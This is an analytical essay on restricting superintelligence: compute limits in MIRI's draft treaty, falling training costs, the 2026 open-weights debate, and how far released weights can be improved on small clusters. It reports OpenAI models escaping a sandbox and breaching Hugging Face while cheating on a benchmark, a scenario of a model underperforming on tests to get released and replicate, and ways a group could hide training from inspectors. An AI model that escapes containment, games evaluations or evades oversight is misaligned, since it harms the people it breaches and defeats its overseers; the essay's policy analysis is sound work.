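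Controlling computing power is appealing because stolen weights are of little use without chips, just as a stolen bomb design is of little use without fissile material. But the amount of computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while physics fixes the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Millions of chips also do ordinary commercial work, so an unexplained purchase of chips is far less suspicious than one of uranium.

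Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect weights as well as chips, mainly to keep both away from rogue actors, and do not suggest that chip controls make it safe to let weights spread. They regard published weights as "irreversibly proliferated" and want a red line against releasing models with the skills of an expert virologist. A terrorist would need only to run such a model, which limits on large-scale training would not prevent.

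They also argue that a voluntary moratorium on AI development would fail, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The MIRI draft answers the second objection with inspectors, registers and the threat of force. Its only answer to the first is that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist.

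### States that stay outside

Even if the United States and China signed a ban, a country that did not sign could download the best open weights and keep developing them. MIRI argues that such a country would soon run short of hardware because signatories would refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them. It might still rent signatories' chips remotely, but inspectors would check that nobody used them for prohibited work. Its existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Without large numbers of new ones, it could not complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time or run the largest models at a competitive price.

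Members would also bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching, equipping or otherwise helping banned research anywhere, so that a researcher could not escape the rules by moving abroad. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing clusters, while those that refused would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and eventually sabotage. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

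MIRI's examples are North Korea and Iran, which are only partly encouraging. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The treaty has survived that failure, along with the arsenals of India, Pakistan and Israel, because the world can tolerate the danger of a few extra nuclear powers. A ban on superintelligence would have no chance to recover from a similar failure if its supporters are right about the stakes.

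MIRI concedes that better algorithms in an outside country could eventually cancel the members' advantage in hardware, but expects this to take many years because a country with few chips could run few experiments. That is plausible for a country starting from its own models, but one that started from the published weights of a model close to superintelligence would have much less research left to do, and could use that model to do it.

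### If methods keep improving

Every part of this approach gets harder as the compute needed for a given capability falls. The threefold annual drop the draft assumes comes from data on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also reports that pre-training needs several times less compute each year, although its author distrusts the exact numbers.

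Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, a threefold annual drop would bring the limit to about five after one year and below a single chip after three. Even if the research restrictions held the improvement to 30% a year, the limit would fall to roughly one chip after a decade. These figures assume that 16 chips is only just safe at the start, and Scher and colleagues hope for more margin. But they agree that if the old trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring those would be feasible or desirable.

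The draft's lead author has since concluded that the threefold figure is probably much too low. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher measured how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach it fell over time. One way of averaging the results gave a 60-fold drop each year and another gave 16-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the truth lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

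A commenter objected that the method was unreliable because the rates for different scores ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold. The commenter also suspected that two unusually inefficient models had distorted the result. Scher removed both and got rates of 44-fold and 16-fold. Newer models may have trained on material resembling the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it was. Still, the commenter agreed that threefold was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

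The difference matters because the draft's limits were based on a judgement about 2025 methods, and MIRI imagined a treaty taking effect one or two years later. After two years at the old rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Scher's rate, it would achieve what had taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold for a frontier model under California law. Negotiators could set a lower limit, but each reduction would bring more developers and smaller clusters under the treaty's controls.

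A ban would probably stop part of this progress, because trailing developers would run out of new advances to copy. They now catch up quickly because they can distil the outputs of stronger models and because a leader's success shows them what is possible.

Research on past algorithmic progress gives this position some further support. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the efficiency gains in pre-training over the past decade came from innovations that help more as developers use more compute. Innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency less than tenfold in total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method that doubles efficiency in a tiny training run but raises it a thousandfold in an enormous one. If progress works this way, someone with 16 chips gains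 far less from new methods than the headline rates imply, and limits on large clusters also slow the discovery of better methods.

This is probably the best evidence that chip controls could last, but it concerns people who train from scratch. Anyone who downloads a finished model gets the benefit of every innovation its developer applied at full scale, without needing that scale. The finding provides little evidence about how far a small cluster could improve such a model by post-training.

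### A plan for the models of 2025

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, and MIRI describes the limits in its proposed treaty as a gamble. The gamble is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little with the methods known when the treaty takes effect, and that 10²² FLOP is too little with any methods researchers might discover illegally afterwards. One commenter thought 10²⁰ FLOP, about a day of computation on a single H100, might be enough. Inspectors could not enforce a limit that low, so the commenter advised designing a plan that doesn't require one.

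Scher and colleagues propose their scheme for the models of 2025 and do not claim that it would hold for much stronger ones. They believe it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but expect advances in capability or method to weaken it. In August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by being run, which is why the draft can leave small clusters alone and permit inference on large ones. If a model could do so, inspectors would have to monitor what every copy was doing, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether that would be difficult or impossible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI, along with the spread of hardware and better algorithms. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, warns that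 governments may be unable to tell when they reach the point of no return.

The draft also has an advantage over a threshold ban. It halts large training runs, so its inspectors would mostly deal with models that already existed when it took effect. A threshold ban would let companies keep training up to the edge of superintelligence. If the weights of those models then spread, inspectors would have to contain them with chip rules that MIRI designed for much weaker models.

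## The case against restricting weights before danger is shown

Supporters of early weight controls, like supporters of chip controls, want governments to act before any AI system has caused a catastrophe. Their opponents would let developers publish weights until someone shows that this is dangerous. These opponents include chipmakers, academics who doubt that superintelligence is coming, and safety researchers who fear it more than anything else. They agree on little beyond this position and differ on what would count as showing danger.

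### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, it was clearly the strongest open model so far, and only two closed models scored higher on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. American officials reportedly considered barring US companies from using Chinese open models. The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

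Twenty-five companies initially signed the open-weights letter, which NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026), none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed within days, but Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put it above 270 a day later.

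The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without paying to train their own or to use a frontier model for simple tasks. Competition spreads from model developers to cloud providers, chipmakers and application companies, and this lowers prices. Customers who run a model on their own machines keep control of their data, can adapt the model to their needs and don't depend on a single supplier.

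The signatories also agree with supporters of early control that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think prohibition is the wrong response, since closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

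Many of the signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from models that only they hold. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accused the signatories of wanting cheap models to complement products they had no intention of giving away. He thought the late signatures from OpenAI and Google suggested that companies gave up nothing by signing. Critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

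The letter's scope matters more for a threshold ban than its signatories' motives. The letter never mentions superintelligence or models close to it, so a company could sign it and still refuse to publish a precursor model.

### Whether openness helps defenders

On safety, the signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. In an example from that same month, OpenAI models under test broke out of a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw and breached Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed commercial models refused on security grounds, Axios reported, and the company turned to open models it could run itself.

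The intruders were closed models, which supports the signatories' claim that closed systems can fail badly. The refusals support a narrower conclusion than the letter's, that defenders need some model that will do security work. A developer could also provide one by vetting defenders and relaxing the safeguards on their accounts.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He agreed that open weights expand access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He did not accept that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even if it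 went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

Mowshowitz adds that the security record of open-source software is a poor guide to the security of open weights. A programmer can read source code, find a flaw and submit a correction. Researchers can experiment on published weights, but they cannot read trillions of numbers the way a programmer reads code.

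Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer better evidence for the letter's side than the letter contains. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they discuss automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many odd inputs until it breaks. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems being tested. But when the first internet worms appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and teenagers brought down major websites.

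Narayanan and Kapoor expect someone planning a biological attack to struggle with steps that a model cannot perform, such as obtaining materials, using specialised equipment and acquiring practical know-how. Governments can guard those steps by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Amodei worries that a strong enough model would make such steps easy. Defences outside the model may well be enough in some fields but not in others, since a company can often patch software in days but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

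None of this applies easily to superintelligence. The letter's argument depends on defenders having models as capable as the attackers'. Under a threshold ban, a group that secretly crossed the threshold would have a superintelligence, while everyone who obeyed the law would be limited to weaker systems.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out their general case a year earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they reject some of the assumptions behind the usual idea of superintelligence. They argue against nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI. Such policies include export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights.

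Opponents of early restrictions on weights doubt that governments could enforce them. Many organisations already share their complete code, data and training methods, and even a frontier training run is cheap for a government. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, and falling training costs would push inspectors towards increasingly draconian surveillance.

Nonproliferation would also concentrate power. If most applications relied on a few models, a flaw in one model would expose every application built on it, much as worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access that safety work needs. Narayanan and Kapoor call the policy brittle because a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defences when somebody leaked the weights or found a cheaper way to train a model.

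Narayanan and Kapoor instead favour resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb harm and go on working. It includes measures taken beforehand to make an attack less likely to succeed and measures that limit the damage afterwards. In cybersecurity, for example, governments could pay for AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, and reward people who report flaws in them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little of this. Building resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

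The 2026 essay adds an argument about liberty. It objects that a restriction on release is precautionary and falls on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, and that governments may impose it through emergency powers, outside normal lawmaking. The essay compares this to the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The essay also challenges supporters of AI restrictions to say where they would stop if limits on open weights failed, and whether they would next limit access through servers or where researchers may travel.

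MIRI's draft treaty already provides for restricting research and tracking where key researchers work, which partly answers that challenge, but few readers who share Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns will find this reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about enforcement apply to a threshold ban as much as to weight controls, since cheaper training would weaken a ban even if no weights leaked. They do not think chips are comparable to enriched uranium, although supporters of chip controls would point to the concentrated supply of chips. They regard export controls as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open models and paid access leave the public only a few months behind the frontier.

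That last point is partly circular. Open models are one reason the gap is so short, so their existence cannot show that restricting them would achieve nothing. But a country acting alone would gain little, because developers elsewhere would keep publishing.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and consider three of them useful whether or not they are right about superintelligence. They acknowledge that the fourth, which includes promoting open model releases, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously for now and being ready to change course, but that would not bring back weights that developers had already published.

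### Deaths now and safety later

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects that publishing sufficiently capable models would kill people, but thinks those most worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) makes this argument, starting from Anthropic's disclosure that it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt thought other companies probably had such models or soon would, and asked what would happen if they published the weights.

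Greenblatt's estimate is about 100,000 deaths a year on average, nearly all from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Covid killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%":

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 expected deaths a year

An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year requires a probability nearer 0.3%, or some allowance for pandemics worse than Covid. Greenblatt calls the figure very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, more than Greenblatt expects open release to add to the economy.

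Greenblatt thinks this harm is outweighed by a lower risk from later and far more powerful systems. Open weights let safety researchers outside the companies retrain a model freely, remove its refusals and study its internal workings. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people in a population of 8 billion. A year of open releases would therefore prevent as many deaths as the 100,000 it causes if it reduced the later toll by one part in 16,000.

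The required benefit is so small that the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether open release lowers or raises the later risk. If it raised the risk by one part in 16,000, expected deaths would double from the original 100,000 to 200,000. Greenblatt concedes that open weights probably do some harm by helping outsiders advance general capabilities, but thinks the benefits are larger. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the whole calculation because they see no past record or reliable model from which to derive such probabilities.

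Commenters on the post doubted the research benefit. One saw little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest models, and thought they mostly worked with models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Someone replied with examples of work on 70-billion-parameter models and predicted that researchers would move to larger ones. If smaller models are enough, companies could publish those and keep their strongest weights private without hindering safety research much. Mowshowitz mentions that companies could also let researchers study a model's internals on company servers. Greenblatt agrees that better access of this kind would make open release much less valuable.

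Greenblatt thinks open release probably starts to do more harm than good when models can speed up algorithmic progress to perhaps 1.5 times its normal rate, so that a year's improvement takes eight months. The same applies if models can replicate and adapt on their own, which Segerie had proposed as a limit. Both thresholds concern whether a model could help build, or become, something more dangerous, so they are closer to a definition of a precursor model than anything in the industry letter.

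Nobody knows how close current models are to the 1.5 figure. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working as if they were 1.6 times faster, but engineering is only part of research. In July 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) modelled the effect on Anthropic's researchers. If coding had taken half their time and AI multiplied their output of code by eight, the simplest formula gives

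8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the research productivity.

Other assumptions gave estimates between 2.3 and 2.9. METR warned that AI-written code may be wordier or less useful than the code it replaced, so the true figure could be lower. Algorithmic progress could also speed up by less than researchers' productivity does if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Two weeks later, METR (2026) found it credible that AI was accelerating algorithmic progress but hard to tell by how much. It tested AI agents on a standard contest to make a small language model train faster. In preliminary runs, the agents were better value than human programmers only up to a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. A regulator who adopted Greenblatt's threshold today would have to enforce a number that specialists cannot yet measure.

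### Saving political capital

Greenblatt also thinks a campaign against open models would have significant political downsides, because many important groups like them. Scott Alexander developed this argument in August 2026 on Astral Codex Ten. He says people hate preparing for disasters but love reacting to them, often excessively. Someone who demands even a small sacrifice in advance will sound like a tyrant, but after the first deaths people will see calls for restraint as weak. He concludes that safety advocates should use their limited influence on early action only when waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

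Alexander argues that hacking does not meet that condition. Criminals with open models may do billions of dollars of damage, but he says governments will step in long before the internet collapses. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but still expects a warning. The median incident on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an AI-assisted anthrax campaign that killed two people would make governments panic.

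He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold stage. But he expects better tools to produce more attempts, and thinks hacking would get the public's attention anyway.

Apart from tactics, Alexander argues that people who own their AI will be freer than people who rent it on a company's terms, so supporters of open weights deserve a chance to prove that defenders can cope. He would be shocked if they succeeded, and he acknowledges that the experiment could destroy the world, but he sees little downside to finding out.

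His advice leaves some room for a ban on superintelligence. He does not object to campaigning for a policy that is good for other reasons and happens to restrict open models, as long as its supporters admit the side effect. A treaty that halted large training runs would fit that description.

### Testing before release

Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. But he would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

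Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, thinks that Anthropic and the letter's signatories do not differ much, since both oppose a ban on Chinese open models. They differ more on timing. Amodei's scheme would require developers to let someone test for danger before publication, whereas the signatories would tie protections to demonstrated harms. This is their most important difference when weights cannot be recalled. Narayanan and Kapoor are hostile to nonproliferation, but they are closer to Amodei on this point than that might suggest. They rank voluntary evaluations before release among the milder interventions and think that, done well, these could give defenders more time.

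Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails testing. Since later training can remove an open model's safeguards, a failed test might in practice prevent the developer from publishing it. Amodei hopes new training methods will provide a better answer, including research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on building models in modules. He also acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, and thinks a shared fear of biological weapons might make that possible.

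### If the first clear sign comes after release

All these approaches allow some weights to be released before anyone has proved that they are dangerous. If the proof comes later, governments can restrict the next model but not the one already released. Mowshowitz expects that smaller disasters, caused by people misusing AI, would probably come before any complete loss of control and give governments a chance to react. But Mowshowitz also fears that governments will do little until something catastrophic happens, and that by then only pervasive surveillance would work, which would leave everyone less free than if the weights had been kept private.

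Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about what the Hugging Face breach, an early warning, shows about how people respond to warnings. Alexander lists it with 9/11 and Covid as evidence that the public reacts once a threat becomes real. Mowshowitz thinks the weak reaction shows that people must get hurt before the public responds. The timing supports Mowshowitz's view, at least on open weights, because the industry letter came out in the same month as the breach and gathered most of its signatures afterwards. But the intruders were closed models, so the breach gave nobody an obvious reason to restrict open ones.

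Tests before release can find danger before it causes harm, but they can miss abilities that outsiders bring out later, as Nesov argued about Llama 3. A model might also hide what it can do. One commenter on Greenblatt's post thought the most likely way for open release to cause extinction was that a powerful model would deliberately underperform in its developer's tests, be published, and begin to replicate. A better test could catch this, but it would be too late if the test were run after publication.

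Alexander makes an exception for this kind of danger. He writes that a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would try not to alarm anyone until it was ready, so waiting for it to reveal itself would be foolish, and that preparing for it could take years of research. But he does not conclude that governments should restrict open weights now. He expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. A threshold ban would remove that protection, for the same reason that it weakens Kokotajlo's reply to Dickson. By Alexander's own standard, someone who wants such a ban therefore has reason to act on precursor weights before any warning sign appears.

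Greenblatt thinks large AI companies and governments probably would not want to publish models that could greatly speed up AI research or replicate on their own, so safety advocates mostly need not worry about preventing deliberate releases of such models. Greenblatt acknowledges that a company might underestimate its model, or might give away even a very capable one to increase sales of something else. Moonshot has not shown the predicted restraint so far. It published Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on a major index, although nobody has established that the model has either of the capabilities Greenblatt describes.

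## How much work separates a precursor model from superintelligence

Whether the release of a model like Kimi K3 endangers a later ban depends on how far other people can improve it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can measure how far any model is from becoming one. But researchers have measured how much people improved existing models after release, and what those people needed besides the weights. Some trained the weights further, while others gave the model better tools and prompts or let it compute for longer before answering. Someone with the weights could also run many copies of a model to do AI research, in the hope of developing something better.

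### Learning from a stronger model

OpenAI did not publish the method it used to teach o1 to reason at length, so Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest one that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They then dropped most of the questions that either of two open models could already answer, and chose the 1,000 examples that Nesov cited, covering 50 subjects and favoring long chains of reasoning.

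Next they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, the training would have used only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one four-hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty would require a report.

The 2024 AIME is a 30-problem contest for strong American high-school students. The model solved 8 of the problems before the training and 15 after it. A trick at inference raised this to 17, or 56.7%. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the software blocked the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to correct its mistakes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 49.0% to 59.6%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored lower on the contest, at 44.6%, but much higher on the science questions, at 73.3%.

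The examples probably taught the model few new facts. Only 53.6% of them had correct answers, and training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the chosen 1,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. The choice of examples still mattered, since training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results.

Anyone who wants to repeat this needs the weights, half an hour on a small cluster and a stronger model to generate training examples. That model can be an open-weight one such as DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the examples for a later version, s1.1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). But the stronger model's ability seems to limit how good the new model can get. The s1 model scored 56.7% on the AIME, just under the 60.0% of the Gemini model that supplied its examples. DeepSeek trained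 another model of the same size on 800,000 examples from R1, and it scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1.

If everyone obeyed a threshold ban, there would be no superintelligent model to supply training examples. Fine-tuning on examples from the best model in circulation would let holders of old weights catch up with it at almost no cost, but these results give little reason to think it would let anyone surpass that model.

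### Training by trial and error

In principle, reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it needs only a way to score the model's own attempts. A well-documented case is Composer 2, a programming model that the software company Cursor built from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not disclose this at first. It came out after Moonshot employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

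Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning to realistic programming problems inside simulated computers. Cursor later trained the same base further to make Composer 2.5, whose scores appear on the product page, Cursor's *Composer*.

| Programming test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
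|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | (newer version only) |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on a harder version of CursorBench, compared with 52.2 for Composer 2. This is the largest gain in the table, but Cursor built the test from its own engineers' work, so it covers the kind of task the company trained for. Still, Composer 2.5 came within two points of Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, on all three tests.

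Cursor's results suggest that these gains include some new ability, at least in programming. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. If so, training should raise the average score but not the best score from many attempts. Cursor found that both rose, although the original model might still have found the same solutions given a very large number of attempts.

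The computation was on a very different scale from s1. A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from the Kimi base, as The Decoder reported. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the total compute at 85%, or nearly six times what went into the base. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. Suppose Moonshot trained it on only 10 trillion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Then the base took

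6 × 32 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁸⁺⁶ = 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and Cursor's share of Composer 2.5 was about 1.1 × 10²⁵. That is roughly a hundred times the draft treaty's limit on post-training. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about 20 years to do it.

Cursor also needed a great deal besides chips, all of which a secret group with a copy of Kimi K2.5 would lack at the start. Its platform could manage hundreds of thousands of the simulated computers in each cluster. Its engineers wrote their own low-level code for the chips because some ordinary arithmetic shortcuts made training fail after about a hundred steps. The company could draw training problems from real programming sessions, and it has since used customers' reactions as a training signal.

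Each training step changed the weights only slightly, so Cursor could compress the update to a few gigabytes and send it through ordinary cloud storage to separate clusters in the United States and Europe. Those clusters generated the model's attempts and needed no direct link to the training cluster. A group trying to avoid detection by inspectors could therefore generate attempts at many small sites, though it would still need one site with closely connected chips to update the weights.

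Cursor chose to start from scratch for its next model, working with SpaceXAI and using ten times the total compute. This may be partly commercial, since a company that competes with model developers has reason to want its own base model. But it also suggests that a developer with enough chips expects more from a larger new model than from further training of an old one. The draft treaty would prohibit both, so anyone attempting either would have to do it in secret. Composer is fairly good evidence that improving open weights with a lot of compute is easy to notice.

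### Better tools and longer thinking

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor ran the same weights in its own harness, with little more than a one-line request to solve the problem, and got 65.1. The 7.9-point gap is almost as large as the 8.6 points that all of Cursor's training for Composer 2 added in the same harness.

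Developers may report scores from favourable settings, so some of the gap could be an artefact. But the developer's score is not always the higher one. GLM-5, an open model from Z.AI, scored 56.2 on Terminal-Bench in Z.AI's own report and 59.6 in Cursor's test. An outsider with a good harness can evidently get more out of a model than its developer did, and a test before release can miss this extra performance.

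This kind of improvement requires skilled programmers and enough hardware to run the model, but no training, so limits on training FLOP do not cover it. The draft's research restrictions do not cover prompting either. How much this kind of improvement can add is harder to judge. Tools can let a model search the web, run code or work through a task too long to fit in its context window, which Composer 2 does by writing itself summaries. They help a model use abilities it already has, but nobody has shown that they can make a model that is mediocre at some kind of reasoning better at it than every human.

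Longer thinking has shown similar limits. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept adding "Wait", the gains levelled off after about six additions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops. They also gave the original Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each question and took the most common answer, but it still did not match the fine-tuned model. A model usually cannot deduce a fact it lacks by thinking longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that extra thinking was not an effective way to improve answers that depend mainly on knowledge.

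These results cover particular methods and mostly models from 2025, so they do not establish a permanent limit on what inference can achieve. Scher and colleagues see early signs, beginning with o1, that progress may come to depend less on large training runs, and they admit that this shift could undermine their plan if governments delay.

### What sixteen chips can do

Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 16-bit kind but twice as fast. At half that speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, the cluster manages

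16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

At that rate, a group using unmonitored hardware could reach 10²² FLOP, where the duty to report begins, in 7.3 days, and 10²³ FLOP, the limit on post-training, in about 73 days. It would be breaking the reporting rule after the first week, but inspectors would learn of this only from an informant or by chance.

Algorithmic progress shortens these times. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, three years of progress cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 27 (3³). The table applies this reduction to the same 16 chips.

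| Size of run with present methods | Time now | Time for an equivalent result after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (reporting begins) | 7.3 days | 6.5 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit on post-training) | 73 days | 2.7 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit on training) | 2 years | 27 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 20 years | 9 months |

The largest models are less of a concern because training them takes so much memory. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, its pending correction and some running averages. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about half a terabyte, which fits easily in the 1.28 terabytes of 16 H100s. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 26 terabytes. The group could still freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a common method that takes much less memory,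 but it could not update every weight the way Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

The threefold rate could also be too high or too low. Ho and colleagues estimated it in 2024 for pre-training, and small clusters may gain less. Scher later guessed a rate of 20-fold a year, but only for a single year. If that rate held for three years, it would cut the two-year run to about two hours.

Post-training may advance in jumps instead, as it did with s1. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer (the network design behind current language models) cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress in a single step. An equally large advance in fine-tuning or inference would worry them more, because it could arrive with little warning, whereas steady progress would give the treaty's technical body time to lower the limits.

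### Research by copied models

So far the holder has needed someone else's ideas, but a strong enough model might supply its own. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". If a precursor model could do even part of this design work, anyone who stole or downloaded its weights could use it for research that would otherwise require a staff.

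AI already speeds up research at the companies that build it. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, based on unusually deep access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

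Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public. The result also concerns a company with a vast supply of chips, so the lack of a bottleneck there is weak evidence that somebody with 16 chips would not face one.

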